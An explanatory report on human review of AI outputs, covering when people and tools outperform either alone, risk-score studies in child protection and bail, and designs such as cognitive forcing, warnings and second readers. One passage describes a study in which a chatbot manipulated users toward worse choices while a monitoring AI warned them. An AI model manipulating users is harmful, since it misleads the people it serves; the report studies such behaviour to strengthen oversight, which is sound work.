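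Practice with feedback has better support. Fan describes a trial in which Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their performance improved by about one standard deviation. The feedback probably has to be specific. Alsaiari and colleagues found that students revised their work less often when prompts only asked them to reflect than when feedback also told them what to change. A housing office could have reviewers judge some letters without the tool and then show them what they missed, though nobody has tested whether this maintains their skills over several years.

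Managers may also struggle to enforce unaided practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did.

Rotating reviewers is easier in some kinds of review than in others. Someone reviewing letters can hand over after any letter, but someone supervising a continuous process has to pass on an understanding of its current state. If a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to gain that understanding, changing supervisors every half hour would protect attention but leave each one catching up for at least half of the turn.

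Mitchell and colleagues suggest using planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An office could reduce that risk by telling reviewers how many errors it plants and reporting the tool's real error rate separately.

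## When a person and a tool together outperform either alone

Complementarity means that a person and a tool together do better than the better of the two alone. This standard is demanding because a reviewer can do much better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool alone. Even an attentive, skilled reviewer can make a tool's results worse by overriding correct answers.

### The condition for complementarity

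Suppose a tool gives the right answer in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share h of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers by overriding them. Their joint accuracy is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term counts the right answers that she leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that she corrects. The result is higher than a, the tool's own accuracy, only if:

(1 − a)h > af

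Suppose a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of its errors but changes 3 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 of the 50 errors but introduces an average of 28.5 new ones, so accuracy falls to 94.15 per cent. Accuracy falls despite her low rate of spoiling right answers because the tool gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

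Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − a)f gives h/f > a/(1 − a), so the reviewer has to be more selective when the tool is better.

| Tool's accuracy | h must be more than | Largest f that a reviewer with h = 40% can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times f | 10% |
| 90% | 9 times f | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 times f | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 times f | 0.4% |

Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the reviewer working alone. If she would be right 97 per cent of the time without the tool, a joint accuracy of 96 per cent is a loss. An error counts as corrected only if the final answer is right, so a doctor who replaces the tool's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one has not raised h.

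### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are harmful, that the tool's 50 errors are 20 misses and 30 false alarms, and that the reviewer has the same h and f for both kinds of case.

| | Tool alone | Tool and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 14.4 |
| False alarms | 30 | 44.1 |
| All errors | 50 | 58.5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 230 | 188.1 |

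Review removes 5.6 misses and adds 14.1 false alarms, so it lowers accuracy but still reduces total harm if a miss does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a letter that wrongly tells a tenant to ignore an eviction hearing is easily that much worse than a false alarm. The comparison is harder in child protection, where a false alarm can send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong.

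The result also depends on which errors the reviewer corrects. If all 20 of her corrections were of false alarms, misses would rise from 20 to 22.4 and false alarms from 30 to 36.1. Because both would rise, the review could not be justified however misses were weighted against false alarms.

### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

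| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options, as an output reviewer does. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

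One set of experiments illustrates how the result depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. Participants did several tasks on the same interface, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI. That was below the AI's own score, so they must have replaced at least 5 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones.

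Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool. Another explanation is that people seldom defer in every case, especially when an experimenter has asked for their judgement. Someone weaker than the tool would have to defer almost every time just to match it.

The average is a poor forecast for any single office, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because it uses whichever score was higher, the person's or the AI's. When the two are about equally good, chance tends to inflate the higher score.

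A more important limit is that in over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a loss. The pooled result therefore applies to the usual form of output review but provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

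In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

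Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. The researchers warn that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, since experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Sending people the cases a tool is unsure of

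Google DeepMind tested a way of dividing work between people and software case by case in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had both judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The software ran 50 times per sentence, each time searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about the claim and giving a verdict. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

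The software judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. Online participants were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. On average, five or six participants judged each sentence.

The researchers then kept the software's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the software 60.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, which was higher than the software achieved alone, even though the software was more accurate than the people across all the sentences.

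The complementarity condition explains why. A reviewer who checked every sentence would need an h more than 7 times her f to improve on this software. On the 280 uncertain sentences, where the software is much weaker, an h 1.5 times her f is enough. Reviewers never see the other 1,638 sentences, so they cannot spoil any right answers there, but they also cannot correct the roughly 125 errors, which are more than half of all the errors the software made.

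Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group. Only one significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. It showed search results and quoted evidence but not the software's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, it raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent, and when the verdict was wrong, it did no detectable harm. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the software was right, but significantly lowered accuracy when the software was wrong.

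In a larger run with evidence-only help and majority voting, the combined accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. An office should expect less, for several reasons:

- A single person with this help was right about 75 per cent of the uncertain sentences, compared with 84.5 per cent for the majority. With one reviewer per case, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8 per cent.
- Some participants may have practised in earlier runs, which could account for part of the gain over 89.3 per cent. In a later run with more experienced participants, routing alone reached 90.3 per cent and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them worse.
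- The researchers picked the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which flatters the result a little.

Routing by confidence sends people the cases where the tool is least confident, unlike triage by risk, which sends them the cases most likely to be harmful. A housing office could route letters by confidence if its tool's confidence fell when its accuracy did, which the office would have to check on past letters with known answers. If the tool was wrong about a new tenancy law but its confidence was high, the reviewer would not see the letters affected.

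### The dispute over AI without doctors

If a tool performs better alone than with a reviewer, an organisation has a reason to remove the reviewer. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in an August 2026 article in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that much of medicine is approaching this point. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) correctly describes the article as an opinion piece, though some coverage presented it as a research paper.

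According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), AI already matches or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. The article adds that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that he expects doctors to make more mistakes by overruling AI. In the terms used above, he expects af to exceed (1 − a)h.

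Much of the evidence for the first step comes from tests that favour the software or simplify the work. In one, an OpenAI model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for 20 doctors who worked on 302 of them. In another, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A trial with real patients provides stronger evidence, though it tested only a narrow task. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

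For the second step, the essay relies on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. The review supports a weaker claim than the essay makes, because doctors can fail to improve on AI without making it worse. The DeepMind result is also a counterexample to any general rule, since people improved on a stronger tool when they handled only the cases where its confidence was low.

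The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that some recent studies found that doctors still did as well as AI or better. Two of the authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Owens that doctors "have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself practicing medicine. According to *JAMA Paper Says AI Has Surpassed Human Doctors* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wired* report, he also objected that some of the cited studies contradict the authors. Whyte pointed to research in *Nature* in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. This matters because an AI working alone depends on what the patient thinks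 to tell it.

AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) sets out the association's own position. Under it, doctors remain responsible for weighing risks against a patient's circumstances and for stepping in when technology fails that patient, but they don't have to keep every task they perform today. The paper describes professional duties and gives no figures on how often doctors correct AI's errors or change its right answers to wrong ones, so it cannot settle the dispute.

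Another objection is that the studies measured performance on tasks, which can improve without making patients healthier, as the physician Sumant Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial did not test AI alone, because clinicians used the assistant, but its result is a reason to compare AI alone with AI-assisted doctors on patients' health before removing the doctors.

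### Hotline workers who resisted wrong scores

Emanuel and his co-authors blame part of the loss on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when it is more accurate. This is one cause of under-reliance, in which reviewers replace the tool's right answers with wrong ones and so raise f. Reviewers need to override the tool where it is wrong and follow it elsewhere, because simply overriding less often would lower h as well as f.

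Child-protection hotlines provide some of the best field evidence on whether people can do this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the report is labeled "mandatory" and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

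The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs into some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the software should have displayed and compared it with what workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports.

Workers often resisted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw.

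Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. In the lower score ranges, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but shifted their investigations towards families with higher scores. They could also hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which were correct even where the software's inputs were wrong. They had learned to make these decisions without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after the tool's introduction would do as well.

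The study measured errors against the score that working software would have given, which was only a prediction. It is therefore good evidence that people can limit the damage from faulty software, but it does not establish that they improve on software that works.

### Race and the hotline score

According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that decisions based on the score alone in Allegheny County would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. The findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with the tool's, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction.

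A smaller racial disparity does not show that workers chose the right families to investigate. Workers could narrow the gap by investigating fewer Black families whose children were safe, or by overlooking more Black children who were in danger. Telling these two explanations apart requires information about what happened to the children.

### Trials that followed the children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) obtained such information from hospital records. In their randomised trial of 4,681 cases in an American county, teams of about five child-protection workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

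Children in the group with the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect also fell slightly. The teams had directed more investigations to children at greater risk of harm.

The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so following the score does not explain their results. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score made them focus more on family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills propose that teams also considered whether another investigation would help. A family that social workers already visit every week might have a high score but gain little from one more visit.

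Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the score did better than either teams without it or the algorithm alone. The trial directly compared teams with and without the score. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide by itself, so the comparison with the algorithm relies on estimates of what would have happened if it had. Differences in harm between racial and income groups roughly halved, but this could be due to chance, and only 4 per cent of the children were Black.

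*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second randomised trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there did respond to high scores by placing more of the highest-risk children in foster care and providing more services to them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. The fall in reports does not show that every extra placement was justified, because foster care is a drastic intervention and removing a child from home can itself prevent further reports about that home.

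### Judges whose overrides widened a gap

Discretion has had worse results in some courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap between Black and white defendants' incarceration rates grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

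Overriding a tool more often for one group than another can create a disparity even if the tool treats both groups alike. Suppose it recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 white defendants who pose the same risk, but judges detain 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The average override rate of 15 per cent does not show this difference, so an organisation has to compare override rates between groups.

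Judges may also correct errors in only one direction. A Maryland study, also summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined sentencing recommendations that staff had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but, for violent offences, were more likely to follow those that were too low. Counting only the high recommendations that judges corrected would have made their review look more reliable than it was.

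### What the reviewer has to know

The successful hotline workers had information that the tool lacked or had wrong. They could also consider what an investigation would achieve, not only the outcome the tool predicted. But extra information does not always help. A judge sees a defendant's face and manner, which a risk score does not include, and may give them too much weight.

The complementarity condition determines how strong the reviewer's information must be. If a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 that its answer in a given case is correct. To make an override more likely right than wrong, the reviewer needs evidence that is more than 19 times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right.

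Suppose a letter threatens a tenant over unpaid rent, and the flagging tool, which reads only the letter, passes it as safe. A receipt for the full amount in the tenant's file meets the standard for overriding the tool, because a correct letter would hardly ever have such a receipt on file. A feeling that the letter reads oddly probably doesn't meet it. If reviewers have that feeling about 20 per cent of the tool's wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones, five out of six overrides based on the feeling alone will be mistakes. The feeling may still justify opening the file, or holding the letter if sending a wrong one would be much worse than delaying a correct one.

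Nobody has measured h or f for proposal review, but the same reasoning helps to decide who should do the work. If software has rated a proposal from its questionnaire, a reviewer who reads only the same answers has little basis for correcting the rating. Someone who has spoken to the housing staff may know that they plan to use the letter-drafting system for evictions, a use that does not appear in the questionnaire.

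## Review designs meant to restore independent judgement

A reviewer who sees the software's "safe" label first and approves a letter without opening the tenant's file will miss a receipt in that file. Researchers have tried to prevent such mistakes by changing when reviewers see the software's answer, what else they see, and how managers organise their work. Most of these remedies make reviews take longer, and those that make reviewers more sceptical can also lead them to reject right answers.

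### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. It comes from medicine, where doctors use a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on AI advice with 199 online participants. They showed participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, its list left out the ingredient that needed replacing, so participants could find the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

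In the experiment's three forcing designs, participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice and its explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table shows how well participants in each condition identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
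|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong answer accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. Accuracy on those questions, a quarter of the total, rose by 19 points, which alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, so participants probably did slightly worse when the AI was right.

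Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design least tended to do best when the advice was wrong. In the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thought. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a short wait.

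### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study of physicians published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, had a more discouraging result. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw.

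The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Every right answer in the last block required overruling the AI, which means they overruled it more often than not. But only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the AI had deteriorated, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

The group that formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the group that saw the AI's answer first, and in the last block it did worse, at 52 per cent against 65. With so few physicians, chance could explain part of that gap, and the study could also have missed a modest benefit. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Real tools also seldom fail as abruptly as the AI in the study did. The researchers call their findings initial evidence.

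The quality of the evidence may explain why forcing people to judge first helped in one experiment but not the other. Judging first is useful if people can find the right answer unaided. People could do that from the photograph of the meal, but the conflicting sounds and images may have left physicians with a wrong or uncertain first opinion.

That would explain why judging first did not help, but not why it might do harm. Perhaps physicians who kept comparing their own answers with those of an AI that was usually right learned to doubt themselves, and went on doubting themselves after it failed. Nobody has tested this. A trial could give physicians clear evidence in some cases and conflicting evidence in others, and vary whether they judged first in each kind of case.

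Judging first can also make people hold on to a wrong answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a customised chatbot, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, so the trial gives no clear reason to prefer either.

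In proposal review, judging first adds little time. A reviewer who will spend two days on a proposal can write down a provisional risk tier before opening the software's rating. For the lone reader in the second housing office, who has 4 minutes per letter, judging first would take up a much larger share of the available time.

### Warnings and traffic lights

Reading a warning takes the reviewer less effort than writing a first opinion, and the warning's wording can matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a simulated medical task how reliable an AI's recommendations were, expressing the same figure either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and adopting the AI's biases. An office could therefore print "wrong in 1 case in 20" beside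 a rating instead of "95 per cent accurate", at almost no cost.

Warnings can also appear at the moment of risk. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them towards a worse hotel. Without warnings, they followed its steering 71.7 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 53.7 per cent when a second AI monitored the conversation and warned them of any manipulation it detected. But when participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers found no clear benefit over no warning.

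The researchers suggest that writing took attention away from the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention. Each version had only 30 participants, so the study may have missed a small benefit from the written reply. The warnings changed people's choices but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation. A badly designed or dishonest monitor could steer people in the same way, so *AI Watchdog* recommends independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

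Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings on 72 physicians. All had at least 10 hours of training in the use of language models, according to the registry entry *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues:

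- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test;
- an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. In the earlier trial from the same university, errors in half the cases had lowered scores by about 14 points. The cues may therefore offset about half of that loss, although the two trials used different physicians and models.

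Qazi and colleagues describe the cues as nudges, but the traffic light also showed physicians which recommendations other models had rated as doubtful. A physician could use that new information without thinking any harder about the other recommendations. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show how much the general accuracy statement contributed. Researchers had also inserted the errors, and other language models may detect inserted errors more easily than natural mistakes, which they might make themselves. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and could make the physician more confident in a wrong answer.

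Nudges may also lose their effect outside a small trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes a study, unrelated to AI, of prompts in patient records that encouraged doctors to follow a guideline for older people with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5 points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

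Explanations are meant to help the reviewer see where the tool went wrong, but many experiments have found that they do not reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to the tasks researchers chose, in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people who wanted to save effort had little reason to check. An explanation should help when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

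Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes to work out from a tenant's file whether a letter gives the right notice period. If the software's explanation is a page of legal reasoning that takes 10 minutes to verify, checking it saves her only two minutes, and she may accept the letter without doing so. If the explanation quotes one clause of the tenancy agreement and links to it, she can check it in a minute, but she may then overlook a later amendment that the explanation doesn't mention. In the DeepMind experiment, quoted evidence helped people more safely than the software's verdict did, which also supports using explanations that point to sources.

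Spitzer and colleagues tested different formats for AI explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, entering each answer as free text. One group saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. A fourth group had no AI.

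| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Their overall result may have been better partly because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

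Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted for whether the model was right. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They point out that this removed the cases where the advice made the most difference. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so even the best format did not achieve complementarity.

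Designers can't assume that showing alternatives will make people think more broadly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete, which discourages doctors from looking for a sixth. But the model made only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and not always in the same cases, so some of the difference between formats may reflect which mistakes were easier to believe.

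### Showing uncertainty

A tool that shows when its confidence is low could help reviewers focus on the cases that need checking. In one version of the meal experiment, the AI stated its confidence whenever it was low. Participants who saw this did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Someone who sees a figure such as "60 per cent confident" must still decide how much checking to do. An office could decide this in advance, for example by requiring reviewers to open the file whenever confidence falls below a set level. This depends on the tool making more errors when its confidence is low.

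The tool can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. The reviewer then has no suggestion to anchor on, but loses useful advice whenever the withheld answer was right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) considers whether withholding some advice might make people who see themselves as experts more willing to accept the rest. Such people tend to discount even good advice, whereas novices tend to follow bad advice, so senior and new reviewers may need different displays. Without prompt feedback, neither group can tell whether the missing advice would have helped.

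### Opposing arguments

Some reviewers accept a wrong answer because they can't think of a reason to doubt it. A second person or program could give them one by arguing against whatever the tool recommends. There is little direct evidence on whether this works. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a chatbot combined the clinician's view with its own in a summary that included critiques, and clinicians who used it did better than those who used conventional resources. But the trial only compared working with and without the chatbot, so we can't tell how much the critiques contributed.

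The main risk is that a critic program can also argue against right answers, and a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. An office could limit the damage by asking for objections only in high-stakes cases and requiring the program to cite a document that the reviewer can check.

### A second independent reader

A second reader may notice what the first missed, but the benefit depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reader catches 80 per cent of harmful letters and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of sound ones, and their errors are independent.

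| Rule for blocking a letter | Harmful letters blocked | Sound letters blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reader objects, no second reading | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two readers objects | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both readers object | 64% | 0.25% |
| A third, equally good reader settles disagreements | 89.6% | 0.7% |

The last rule improves both columns, but if 2 per cent of letters are harmful, it requires about 2.1 readings per letter instead of one. That may be worthwhile for an eviction notice, but it almost certainly isn't for a letter about a dripping tap.

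Real readers are not fully independent and tend to miss some of the same letters. Suppose each reader misses a fifth of harmful letters. Blocking a letter when either reader objects would catch 96 per cent of them if the readers' misses were independent, but 90 per cent if the second reader missed half of those the first missed. The office can avoid adding to this overlap by hiding the first reader's decision and the tool's label from the second reader.

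Software can take the second reader's place in some tasks, as it did for most examinations in the Swedish mammography trial. But several AI advisers may not be a good substitute for independent people. If the advisers agree because they are similar, the reviewer may mistake their agreement for strong evidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which participants saw advice from one or several AIs, discusses the need to balance accuracy against the pressure to conform.

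### Designing the reviewer's job

Changes to the screen do little for a reviewer who has too many cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own assessment towards an AI's:

weight of advice = (final assessment − own assessment) ÷ (AI's assessment − own assessment)

On average, experts moved 51% of the way from their own figure to the AI's, so one who started at 40 and saw the AI give 60 would typically finish at about 50. They moved further under time pressure. Giving reviewers more time per case should make them more independent, but the office would have to hire more reviewers or review fewer cases.

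The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* explored how people experience oversight and what they want from it. Twelve students and researchers with grading experience, working in groups of three, oversaw an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer, which they soon found inefficient and frustrating. They then looked for a subset worth checking, such as unusual answers, tests with zero or full marks, and students who had narrowly failed. Some also discussed checking whatever was easiest or most enjoyable, which relieves boredom but may miss the worst errors.

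Afterwards the participants designed their own software for the task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Two groups removed the "accept" button from individual tests, because it encouraged them to grade each one again, and kept only a button to finish the whole job. Removing it could also prevent false assurance, but would not suit a process in which someone must take responsibility for each decision.

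The researchers combined these ideas with an established model of good work to produce 12 design considerations, several of which concern variety and feedback. For example, an office could mix different kinds of letter in a reviewer's queue, show the reviewer how many tenants a correction affected, and let reviewers discuss odd cases. The drawback of variety is that someone who switches between rent arrears and repairs needs to know both.

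Participants also wanted their work to matter, which can affect the kinds of error they look for. One found it satisfying to prevent unfair fails but disliked taking marks away, reasoning that an overly generous grade does not hurt the student. A housing reviewer with similar motives might work hard to correct overly harsh letters but overlook those that wrongly reassure tenants. The workshops are useful for spotting such problems but did not measure whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors.

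Feedback about the tool has to come partly from results pooled across reviewers. If the tool's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent, a reviewer who learns the outcome of 10 cases can expect to see four errors instead of one, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck. With 20 such reviewers, the office would see about 80 errors in 200 cases instead of 20, and could hardly miss the change. According to Neely, the researchers in the heart-sound trial also recommend monitoring by the organisation.

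Someone then needs the authority to stop the tool. Reviewers also need a smaller power, such as holding a single letter for a day. This will sometimes delay correct letters, but a mistaken objection does less harm when the hold is short, so reviewers can use it before they are certain.

### Matching remedies to causes

According to Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and two colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Prompting reviewers to think supplies none of these, but it can help a reviewer who has all four and is not using them.

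| Why the reviewer passes an error | Remedy most likely to help | Remedy unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Has the evidence and time but accepts the first answer she sees | A judgement before the advice, or a brief warning | More documents |
| Cannot see the evidence | Source documents, or an explanation that links to them | A longer pause |
| Sees the evidence but cannot interpret it | A second reader with the right expertise | A written first opinion |
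| Has too many cases | Fewer cases or more staff | A written reply to each warning |
| Cannot stop the output | Authority to hold it | A better explanation |
| Has little reason to check | Better incentives, such as rewards for finding planted test cases | A confidence score |

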